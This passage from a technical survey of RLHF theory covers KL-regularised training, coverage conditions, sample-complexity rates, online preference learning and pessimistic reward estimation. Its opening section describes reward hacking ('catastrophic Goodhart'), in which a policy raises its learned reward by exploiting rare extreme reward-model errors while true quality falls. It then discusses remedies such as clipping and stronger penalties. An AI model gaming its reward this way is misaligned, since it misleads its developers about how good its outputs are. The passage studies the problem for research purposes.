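The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training reaches them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the learned reward and the KL divergence, which could still improve the true reward. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence near a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting $\beta$. Once most of the learned reward comes from rare extreme responses, a policy can raise its score by making those responses more extreme and giving up some quality in the others.

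A commenter on the forum version, *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, objected that training can learn from extreme rewards only if it samples them, and that developers could then easily spot them as outliers. Kwa called this a fair criticism and softened a statement that observers could not tell a policy that had learned from such rewards from the reference policy. Kwa was still concerned about future training methods that generalise better to situations they never sampled, or whose rewards people cannot inspect.

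Clipping the learned reward also prevents the failure and makes Song and colleagues' theorem apply. Clipping is harmless if very high scores are always errors. But if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as for a system that trades stocks, Kwa and colleagues note that clipping removes the incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

#### Stronger penalties on large ratios

Another remedy is to replace the KL penalty with one that grows faster with the density ratio. The forum post proposes capping the ratio. With a cap of $K$, the mean absolute error under the trained policy is at most $K$ times its value under the reference policy, no matter how heavy the error's tail is.

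Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a smoother version, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha=2$ it is the logarithm of the average density ratio, which makes it a function of the chi-squared divergence that other methods use as a penalty. In the example with $P(U>t)=t^{-3}$, the policy that raised the mean reward to 16.5 has a KL divergence of 0.0003 but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 18.

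Their Theorem 5.2 assumes that the probability of a reward more than $t$ from its mean falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$, for some scale $K$ and some $\theta>0$. Values of $\theta$ below 1 allow heavy tails. The expected learned reward can then rise by at most an amount of order $(D_\alpha+c)^{1/\theta}$, where $c$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\theta$, so it cannot grow without limit at a fixed divergence. The theorem does not cover power-law tails such as $t^{-3}$, but the earlier Cauchy-Schwarz argument does at $\alpha=2$ if the reward has finite variance under the reference policy. Both results limit how much the learned reward can rise, but neither shows that the true reward improves.

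Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with KL and Rényi penalties. They too found that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each learned reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. A stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for the true reward. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but typically rose and then levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

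The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength. Raising a reward of 2 to the eighth power gives 256, so the transformation changes the scale of rewards as well as their tails, and a penalty with $\beta$ fixed at 1 becomes much weaker relative to the rewards. The Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so with the same $\beta$ its penalty is at least as strong. A KL penalty with a larger $\beta$ might have prevented part of the collapse.

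## How fast regret falls against the KL-regularised optimum

The guarantees so far bound regret by a multiple of the reward model's root-mean-square error, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Once the target accuracy is small compared with $\beta$, four times as many comparisons can cut regularised regret to a quarter. This faster rate comes from the curvature of the penalised objective near its maximum, and it still requires coverage.

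### Regularised regret as a squared error

The identity in the previous section holds for any reward function. With the true reward in place of the learned one, it expresses the regularised regret of any policy as a KL divergence, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\beta(\hat\pi)=J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

If training solves the penalised problem exactly, this divergence depends only on the reward model's error $e=\hat r-r^*$. Both policies reweight the same reference policy, so $\hat\pi$ is proportional to $\pi^*_\beta\,e^{e/\beta}$. Now add the error gradually. For $t$ between 0 and 1, let $\pi_t$ be the best penalised policy for the reward $r^*+te$, so that $\pi_0=\pi^*_\beta$ and $\pi_1=\hat\pi$. For a single prompt,

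$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)=\frac t\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}\big[e^{te/\beta}\big].$$

The derivative of the right-hand side in $t$ simplifies to $t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)/\beta^2$. Integrating from 0 to 1 and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\beta(\hat\pi)=\frac1\beta\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)\,dt\;\le\;\frac1{2\beta}\max_{0\le t\le1}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e).$$

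Regularised regret is therefore at most a squared reward error divided by $2\beta$. *Sharp Analysis* (Zhao et al.) proves a version with the mean squared error in place of the variance and $1/\beta$ in place of $1/(2\beta)$. The variance suits comparison data because adding a constant $c(x)$ to the learned reward does not change it.

The regret has no term proportional to the reward error. A small error moves some probability from one response to another, which changes both the expected reward and the penalty in proportion to the error. At the regularised optimum these two changes cancel, since otherwise a small move in one direction would improve the objective. The earlier four-line proof loses this cancellation when it drops the middle bracket, which equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\hat\pi)$ for the penalised objective.

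In the three-response example, the new bound is 0.0008 at $\beta=1$, where the actual regularised regret is 0.0006. At $\beta=0.1$ the bound is 0.03 and the regret is 0.005, and at $\beta=0.01$ the bound is 15 and the regret is 1.04. The bound is useless at $\beta=0.01$ because the policy gives C half the time somewhere along the path, which makes the variance large, and the bound then divides by 0.02.

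### Fewer comparisons for the same accuracy

A maximum-likelihood fit to $N$ comparisons has a mean squared error of order $1/N$ on the data. The older bounds take the square root of this error, so reaching a target regret of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. The new bound uses the squared error directly, which reduces the requirement to the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, multiplied by a factor that depends on coverage.

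Suppose a prompt has two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, and labellers compare them $N$ times. If the true rewards are close, the estimated reward difference has a variance of about $4/N$. Under a policy that gives each response half the time, the expected variance of the reward error is then about $1/N$, so the expected regularised regret is about $1/(2\beta N)$, or $5/N$ at $\beta=0.1$.

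Without a KL penalty, the policy always gives the response that won more comparisons. Its expected ordinary regret is highest when the true reward difference between the responses is about $1.5/\sqrt N$. The policy then picks the worse response 23% of the time, with each mistake losing that difference in reward, so the expected regret is about $0.34/\sqrt N$.

| Target $\varepsilon$ | Comparisons for regularised regret, $\beta=0.1$ | Comparisons for ordinary regret, no penalty |
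|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 116,000 |
| 0.0001 | 50,000 | 11.6 million |

The table shows how the number of comparisons needed grows with the accuracy required. Its two columns measure different kinds of regret, so it does not show that the penalty lets us find a good policy with fewer comparisons. The penalty's advantage starts only when $\varepsilon$ is below about a quarter of $\beta$. For larger $\varepsilon$, the penalty is too weak to affect how many comparisons are needed.

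The lower bound in *Sharp Analysis* has the same transition. For any $\beta$ below 1/4 and $\varepsilon$ below 1/256, Zhao and colleagues construct preference-learning problems on which every algorithm needs at least the order of

$$\min\left(\frac1{\beta\varepsilon},\;\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\right)\log|\mathcal R|$$

comparisons, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the effective size of the class of reward functions. No method can therefore beat the $1/\varepsilon$ rate on all problems.

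### Which policies the data must cover

The variance in the bound is an average over the policies $\pi_t$, but the fit controls the error only on the data. Every $\pi_t$ is the best penalised policy for some bounded reward function, so all of them lie in the KL ball that Song and colleagues use. With KL-ball coverage and rewards between 0 and $B$, Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed is, up to logarithms, of order

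$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{KL}}\,e^B\log|\mathcal R|}{\beta\varepsilon}.$$

Song and colleagues' theorem implies a bound of $C_{\mathrm{KL}}^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for the same task. The factor $e^B$ reflects the usual difficulty of learning large reward gaps from labels. The bound with this factor is still proportional to the coverage coefficient, so it is a thousand times larger for a dataset that covers the ball a thousand times worse.

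#### Two-stage sampling

Developers can avoid this multiplication by collecting data twice. Zhao and colleagues first sample responses from the reference policy, have labellers compare them, fit a reward model, and compute the policy that maximises its KL-penalised reward. They then sample new responses from this policy, have those compared too, and refit the reward model on both sets of comparisons.

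The purpose of the first stage is only to bring the reward error below about $\beta$ on every response. Once it has, any policy on the path from the optimum to the final policy has a density ratio of at most $e^4\approx55$ with respect to the intermediate policy. The second set of responses therefore covers the relevant policies up to a constant, no matter how poorly the reference policy covered them. The two stages need comparisons of order

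$$\frac{D^2e^B\log|\mathcal R|}{\beta^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^B\log|\mathcal R|}{\beta\varepsilon}.$$

Here $D^2$ measures coverage through the reward functions. It is the smallest number such that, for every prompt and response and every two reward functions $r,r'$ in the class, some per-prompt constant $b(x)$ gives

$$\big(r(x,y)-r'(x,y)-b(x)\big)^2\le D^2\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x',y')-r'(x',y')\big].$$

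Two reward functions that nearly agree on the reference policy's responses must then nearly agree everywhere. For one prompt with unrelated responses, $D^2$ is about one over the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response. With $d$ linear features, $D^2$ can be as low as order $d$, but only if the reference policy spreads its responses well over feature space.

Since $\varepsilon$ appears only in the second term, the number of samples added by coverage does not depend on $\varepsilon$, but it grows as $1/\beta^2$. The first stage's condition on $D^2$ also applies to every response, so for text it is no easier to satisfy than the other conditions that apply to all responses. It is plausible only if rewards share features.

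#### Covering only the regularised optimum

If a second round of labels is impossible, pessimism can replace it. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract a margin from each fitted reward, which is larger when the data are less informative about that response. With high probability, the resulting reward is nowhere above the true reward, so $e\le0$.

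This one-sided error simplifies the path argument. Moving from the regularised optimum towards the trained policy takes probability away from the responses with the most underestimated rewards. These are also the responses with the largest squared errors, so the mean squared error can only fall along the way. Its value at the start of the path therefore bounds it everywhere:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}\big[e^2\big].$$

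The data only have to cover $\pi^*_\beta$. The theorem assumes that the data come from the reference policy and that the class contains the true reward. It requires a sample size of order $D_*^2\log|\mathcal R|/(\beta\varepsilon)$, where $D_*^2$ averages the coverage measure over the responses of $\pi^*_\beta$ instead of taking the worst response. A lower bound of similar form shows that coverage must multiply the sample size when the dataset is fixed. For any density-ratio bound $C_*$ between 2 and $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, some problem requires at least on the order of $C_*\log|\mathcal R|/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples once $\varepsilon$ is small. This is consistent with the two-stage result, because two-stage sampling collects new responses. The upper and lower bounds use different measures of coverage, and neither measure bounds the other up to a constant.

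The main theorem uses noisy numerical ratings, and an appendix extends it to comparisons. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) proves the same rate for Bradley-Terry comparisons, with the factor $e^B$ explicit. Its method also works when labels are randomly flipped at a known rate to protect labellers' privacy. Flipping a quarter of the labels quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

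Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty also removes the need for a coverage condition. Zhao and colleagues obtain the $1/\varepsilon$ rate this way, without pessimism. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the chi-squared penalty makes a response at most 11 times as probable as the reference policy does, compared with about 22,000 times under the KL penalty, so the trained policy stays close to the data. But the guarantee is relative to an optimum with the same restriction, so the probability of a response that has a reference probability of one in 22,000 could not exceed 0.05%, however good the response was.

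Simulations on two-response problems taken from the lower-bound proofs agree with the theory. Regularised regret fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$ under both the KL and chi-squared penalties. Poor coverage raised this regret under the KL penalty but made no difference under the chi-squared penalty.

#### What coverage costs in the three-response example

The next table applies the four available results to the three-response example at $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, leaving out logarithms and constants. The last row comes from *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which fits the reward model without pessimism. It relies on the KL penalty to limit density ratios to $e^{1/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and 1. The data then need to cover only the reference policy, but the bound contains a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$.

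| Method | What the data must cover | Order of comparisons | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | Every policy in the KL ball | $C_{\mathrm{KL}}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | 10 million |
| Two-stage sampling | Every response, in the first stage | $D^2/\beta^2+1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | 110,000 |
| Pessimism | The regularised optimum | $D_*^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | 20,000 |
| Ordinary fit | The reference policy | $e^{2/\beta}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | 5 trillion |

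Pessimism has the smallest coverage factor here because the regularised optimum gives A 99% of the time and A makes up half the data, so $D_*^2$ is about 2. The poor coverage of C, which largely determines the values in the first two rows, has little effect on it.

#### Problems with many steps

In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (October 2026), Hao, Jiang and Qiu extend the $1/\varepsilon$ rate to problems where a policy takes $H$ actions in a row. They study Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state and updates the estimate after every recorded step. They assume that the data cover the regularised optimum, meaning that its probability of reaching any state and taking any action there is at most $C_*$ times that of the policy that generated the data.

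Without pessimism, the number of recorded trajectories needed contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$. For five steps and $\beta=1$ this is already about $10^{13}$. Adding pessimism removes the exponential and leaves order

$$\frac{H^7\,S\,A\,C_*}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions. So pessimism is not necessary for the $1/\varepsilon$ rate, but the proof without it gives constants that no dataset could meet.

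The data may come from a policy other than the reference policy, as long as that other policy can take every action that the reference policy can take in the states that the optimum visits. The result doesn't transfer directly to language models, because it assumes that the learner observes a reward at every step instead of comparisons, and because its bound is proportional to the number of states, which for text is the number of possible beginnings of a response.

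### Comparisons collected during training

Two-stage sampling is the shortest version of repeated training, in which labellers compare responses generated by the previous round's policy. Responses that have become more probable are compared more often, so errors in their estimated rewards become easier to detect. In the three-response example at $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy produces C 0.5% of the time instead of 0.1%, so the next batch contains five times as many comparisons that can show C's reward is overestimated.

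#### Coverage that improves from round to round

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this loop for DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Each round draws $n$ pairs from the current policy and minimises the usual DPO loss on them. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policies, including the regularised optimum $\pi_{\theta^*}$, have the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\theta^\top\phi}$.

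Let $r_k$ bound the distance between the parameters in round $k$ and $\theta^*$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst feature coverage of the optimum by any policy within distance $r$ of it. One round of training gives, with high probability,

$$r_{k+1}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

up to factors for dimension and reward range. A policy closer to the optimum produces data that cover the optimum better, and better data bring the next policy closer still. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. By the end, $C(r_k)$ is close to 1 and the initial coverage no longer matters.

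A learner restricted to the first model's responses never gets this benefit. Let $R$ be the radius of the allowed parameter region. To bring the parameters within $\delta$ of the optimum, such a learner needs at least the order of $C(R)/\delta^2$ comparisons in the worst case. The loop needs, up to logarithms,

$$\frac{R^2}{\delta^2}+C(R)\log\frac R\delta .$$

With $R=10$, $C(R)=22{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$, leaving out constants, this is about 110,000 comparisons instead of 2.2 million.

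Kim and colleagues describe the convergence as exponential in the number of rounds, which is correct only down to a level set by the batch size. The total number of labels still grows as $1/\delta^2$. Since KL divergence is at most of order $\delta^2$, the total also grows as one over the regularised regret. The gain is that coverage multiplies a logarithm instead of $1/\delta^2$.

Batches must also have a minimum size of order $C(R)$, because the first one has to come from the reference policy. If that batch contains too little information about the optimum, the theorem does not guarantee that the next policy will cover the optimum any better. The constants are also large. With rewards on a scale of 1, they start at about 2,800 before any factor for dimension, so the theorem explains why repeated sampling helps but is not a practical guide to how many labels a developer should buy. Under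 a somewhat stronger assumption about how $C(r)$ grows, it does suggest dividing the labels into large batches at the start and end with smaller ones between, which reaches the same accuracy with fewer labels.

The threshold disappears in a two-round variant that draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to minimise the worst prediction error over all prompts and responses. This variant uses on the order of $dR^2/\delta^2$ comparisons for $d$ features, whatever the first model covers. Computing the distribution requires optimising over the possible responses to every prompt, which is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for free text.

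If each round measures the penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference policy, the reweighting compounds. After $K$ rounds with the same reward, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, as though the penalty's weight were $\beta/K$. Kim and colleagues raise this problem for REBEL, a method that fits policies to reward differences. In the three-response example, ten such rounds at $\beta=0.1$ with an unchanged reward model would end at the policy for $\beta=0.01$, which gives C 97.8% of the time.

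#### Greedy sampling

A learner that collects its own data usually has to explore deliberately, because if it always picks the option that looks best, it may abandon a better one after a few unlucky results. Wu and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can make this exploration unnecessary. Their greedy algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, adds the label to the data, refits the reward model and adopts the policy that maximises the new reward estimate minus the KL penalty. Each of these policies gives every response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its reference probability, so any response that the reference policy can produce can still be sampled.

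The measure of success in this setting is the regularised regret added up over $T$ rounds. For greedy sampling it is at most of order

$$e^{1/\beta}\,d_E\,\log(|\mathcal R|\,T),$$

where the eluder dimension $d_E$ measures how often a new comparison can still be surprising given the earlier ones. A total that grows like $\log T$ means an average per round that falls like $(\log T)/T$, which is the online counterpart of the $1/\varepsilon$ rate. Without a penalty, the total in the worst case grows like $\sqrt T$.

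In simulations with six responses, greedy sampling did almost as well as algorithms that add an exploration bonus. They used $\beta=1$, where $e^{1/\beta}$ is only 2.7, so the results provide little evidence about performance under weak penalties.

Assuming feature coverage can remove the exponential factor. Under this assumption, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that greedy sampling has polylogarithmic total regret, which grows only in proportion to $1/\beta$. Their proof works for a family of strongly convex penalties, so the fast rate is not specific to KL.

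*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies one prompt with $K$ unrelated responses and direct, noisy reward observations. Its algorithm adds an exploration bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried responses. Over $T$ rounds, the total regularised regret is of order $(K/\beta)\log^2T$ when the KL penalty weight $\beta$ is at least $\sqrt{K/T}$. For weaker penalties, it is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms, the same as with no penalty. Nearly matching lower bounds apply in both ranges. With 1,000 responses and 100,000 rounds, the threshold between them is $\beta=0.1$.

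### When β has to be small

All these rates concern regularised regret, which can be tiny while ordinary regret is substantial, as in the three-response example at $\beta=1$. Regularised regret can also understate how much true reward is lost through the reward model's error. Suppose a good response has reward 1 and a reference probability of about one in 22,000, and the only alternative has reward 0. At $\beta=0.1$ the regularised optimum gives each response half the time. A reward model that underrates the good response by 0.028 produces a policy that gives it only 43% of the time. The regularised regret is 0.001, but the error lowers expected true reward by 0.07.

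Reducing $\beta$ narrows the gap between ordinary and regularised regret, but it also removes the fast rate. To guarantee ordinary regret of at most $\varepsilon$ against a comparison policy $\pi$ using the bound from the previous section, one can allow $\varepsilon/2$ for regularised regret and $\varepsilon/2$ for the KL penalty. This requires $\beta=\varepsilon/\big(2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$. The number of samples needed, of order $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, is then of order $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})/\varepsilon^2$, which is the slower $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate.

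Constants that are exponential in $1/\beta$ also become prohibitively large as $\beta$ shrinks. In the three-response example, the policy that always gives A has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the reference policy. A target of $\varepsilon=0.01$ therefore requires $\beta\approx0.007$, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about $10^{60}$.

#### An exploration bonus for DPO

The exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ is a property of online DPO itself, not just a weakness of the proofs. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem with only two responses where the reference policy rarely gives the better one. Online DPO cannot learn that this response is good until it has sampled it. With constant probability, every policy it produces in the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds has regularised regret of at least 1/8. At $\beta=0.01$ that is about 134,000 rounds.

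Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. Each round draws a response $y_i$ from the current policy and a response $\tilde y_i$ from the reference policy, and after $t$ rounds the next policy minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^t\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;+\;\text{the DPO loss on all comparisons so far}.$$

The new term, weighted by $\alpha$, lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already produces. This works as exploration because, at the regularised optimum, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals a response's reward minus the best penalised value available for that prompt. Lowering the probability of familiar responses therefore corresponds to raising the estimate of what other responses could achieve. The next policy earns more reward if that estimate is right, and the next comparisons reveal the mistake if it is wrong.

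Xie and colleagues prove that XPO reaches regularised regret $\varepsilon$ after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms and factors for the reward range, where $\Pi$ is the class of policies and contains the regularised optimum. The coverability coefficient $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the all-policy coverage bound under the best data distribution anyone could choose, instead of under the reference policy. In the two-response problem it is at most 2, since data with equal shares of both responses cover every policy with a ratio of 2. The first model's coverage no longer enters the bound.

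XPO's guarantee has the slower $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate but no factor that is exponential in $1/\beta$. Developers can therefore let $\beta$ shrink as they collect more data, and the bound on regularised regret then also applies to true reward.

For text, however, even the best data distribution may not cover every policy in the class. In general, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at most the number of possible responses, and it is much lower only if the policies are stochastic or very similar to one another. The added term also makes the loss non-convex even for simple policy classes, and Xie and colleagues expect the loss to become harder to minimise as $\beta$ approaches zero.

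## Guarantees from data that covers one good policy

Pessimism can reduce the number of comparisons needed to approach the KL-regularised optimum. It can also bound ordinary regret, the loss in true reward, when a developer has only a fixed dataset. That dataset needs to cover only the policy the developer wants to match.

### Scoring each policy by its worst plausible reward

A pessimistic method has three steps:

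1. Collect every reward function in the model class that explains the labels almost as well as the best fit does. Call this set $\mathcal R_D$.
2. For each policy, compute its lead over the data, meaning its expected reward minus that of responses drawn from $\mu$, under every reward function in the set. Keep the lowest value as the policy's score.
3. Return the policy with the highest score.

In symbols, with $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected reward of $\pi$ when the reward function is $r$,

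$$\underline J(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R_D}\big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)\big],\qquad \hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\underline J(\pi).$$

In the three-response example, suppose 499 of 1,000 comparisons are between A and B, and A wins 62% of them. C is compared once with A and once with B, and wins both. The remaining comparisons pair a response with itself. If the model class allows C's reward to exceed A's by at most 0.1, the best fit is very close to the learned reward used throughout, which gives C 1.1. Let the set contain every reward function under which the recorded labels are at least one-twentieth as probable as under the best fit. The true reward is in this set, because the labels are only 3.3 times less probable under it than under the best fit.

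| Policy | True lead over the data | Lead under the best fit | Lowest lead in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Always B | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.37 |
| Always C | −0.75 | 0.35 | −1.9 |

C ranks first by best fit, but A ranks first by lowest lead. This is because 499 comparisons determine A's lead over B fairly well, while two comparisons are compatible with almost any reward for C.

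The proof is short. If the set contains the true reward, no policy's score exceeds its true lead over the data. So for any comparison policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\big[J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big]-\underline J(\hat\pi)\le\big[J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big]-\underline J(\pi).$$

The second inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The final bound is the amount by which the score underestimates $\pi$, which is small if the data cover $\pi$. It does not include the reward model's error on the trained policy, the term that made it necessary to assume coverage of every policy in the earlier proofs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes this as a general property of optimising lower confidence bounds. In the example, regret relative to always giving A is at most $0.25-0.14=0.11$, whereas the bounds for the policy trained without pessimism were all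 above 1.

### The estimator for linear rewards

For rewards linear in known features, Zhu and colleagues give a version with an explicit formula. Their set is an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$, narrow in the directions along which the compared pairs vary and wide in the others. Leaving out a small term that keeps $\Sigma$ invertible, the lowest value of a policy over this ellipsoid is

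$$\underline J(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top u_\pi-f\sqrt{u_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}u_\pi},\qquad u_\pi=\mathbb E_\pi[\phi(x,y)]-v,\qquad f=\frac C\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}n}.$$

Here $v$ is a fixed reference vector and $C$ a universal constant. The score is the fitted value minus a margin, and the margin is the statistical error $f$ times the coverage factor of that one policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is therefore at most

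$$2f\sqrt{u_{\pi^*}^\top\Sigma^{-1}u_{\pi^*}}.$$

The same bound holds with any other comparison policy in place of $\pi^*$.

No method can guarantee much lower regret. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any $\Lambda\ge2$, with more than six features and enough comparisons, every method has regret of at least the order of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem where the best policy's coverage factor is at most $\Lambda$. The upper bound depends on $\Lambda$, $d$ and $n$ in the same way but also contains the factor $1/\gamma$.

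In the four-response counterexample, the coverage factor of $a_4$, the best response, is about 1, so its margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. For $a_1$ and $a_2$ the factor is about $\sqrt n$, which cancels the shrinking of $f$ and leaves a constant margin far larger than their inflated fitted rewards. A pessimistic policy therefore never chooses them, but it may be slow to choose $a_4$. In this problem $1/\gamma$ is about 19, and even with $C=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the policy needs more than 200,000 comparisons before it prefers $a_4$ to $a_3$, which has zero margin because its features are all zero. Until then the policy chooses $a_3$ and has a regret of 0.1.

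The reference vector $v$ matters because comparisons only give information about differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them gives information about the second weight but none about the first. With $v=0$, the first feature makes both margins very large, but with $v=(1,0)$, the margins depend only on the difference between the responses, which the data cover. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

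### The algorithm for general reward classes

Zhan and colleagues drop the linearity assumption. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, keeps every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a chosen distance of the maximum, and then solves the max-min problem above. The reward may depend on the whole response in any way the class allows.

Their measure of coverage refers to the class of reward functions instead of probabilities alone. For a candidate $r$, let

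$$\Delta_r(x,y_1,y_2)=\big[r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]$$

be the amount by which $r$ underrates the lead of $y_1$ over $y_2$. The preference-specific coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C_{\mathrm{pref}}(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{y_1\sim\pi,\,y_2\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[\Delta_r^2]}}\right\},$$

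where $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference distribution over responses that the developer chooses. The coefficient measures how badly a reward function can underrate $\pi$, relative to its error on the compared pairs. Overrating $\pi$ does not count.

If $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is one of the distributions that produced the compared responses, the coefficient is at most the square root of the policy's largest density ratio. It can be much smaller if the reward class is restricted, and for linear rewards it is never larger than Zhu and colleagues' coverage factor. However, the coefficient can be infinite even when every step has good coverage. In the earlier example with actions $u$ and $v$, the two reward functions agree on every trajectory in the data, so its denominator is zero, but one of them underrates the policy $u,u$ by 2.

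With $N$ comparisons, Zhan and colleagues prove that the regret against $\pi$ is, with high probability, at most of order

$$C_{\mathrm{pref}}(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}N},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the effective size of the class and $\kappa$ again grows exponentially with the reward range. In the worst case over reward classes this is proportional to the root of the density ratio over $N$, which matches their lower bound. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) replaces coverage of whole trajectories by coverage of the target policy's individual states and actions. For language models this gains little, as with the earlier result on coverage of steps.

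#### Why the score is relative to a reference distribution

Without the subtraction, the undetermined constant would distort the scores. Suppose labellers have compared only A and B, equally often represented in the data, and that two reward functions fit the labels equally well:

| Reward function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

Both reward functions give A a lead of 0.5 over B. The lowest raw reward is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for C, so a method using raw rewards would choose C, which the data don't cover. If the first function is the true one, the regret is 0.4. Relative to the data, A leads by 0.25 under both functions, while C trails by 0.15 under the first, so the relative score favours A.

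The subtraction also ensures that the trained policy is at least as good as $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, as long as the set contains the true reward. A policy that reproduces $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has a lead of zero under every reward function, so the trained policy's score cannot be negative. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using a distribution that generated the data as $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

#### Why the algorithm is hard to run

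To score a single policy, the algorithm has to search the set of reward functions that nearly maximise the likelihood for the one that makes the policy look worst. It has to repeat this search as it optimises over policies, because the worst reward function changes with the policy. When the reward function and the policy are both neural networks, no method is guaranteed to find the optimum in either search. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general and suggest turning the likelihood constraint into a penalty term. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* treats the problem as a game between a policy and a model, and proves a sample bound without explicitly constructing the set. In experiments on continuous control tasks, its algorithm performed about as well as existing methods.

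Other approximations replace the set by an estimate of uncertainty for each response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that returns a probability distribution $p$ over rewards and derive the pessimistic reward

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb E_{r\sim p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

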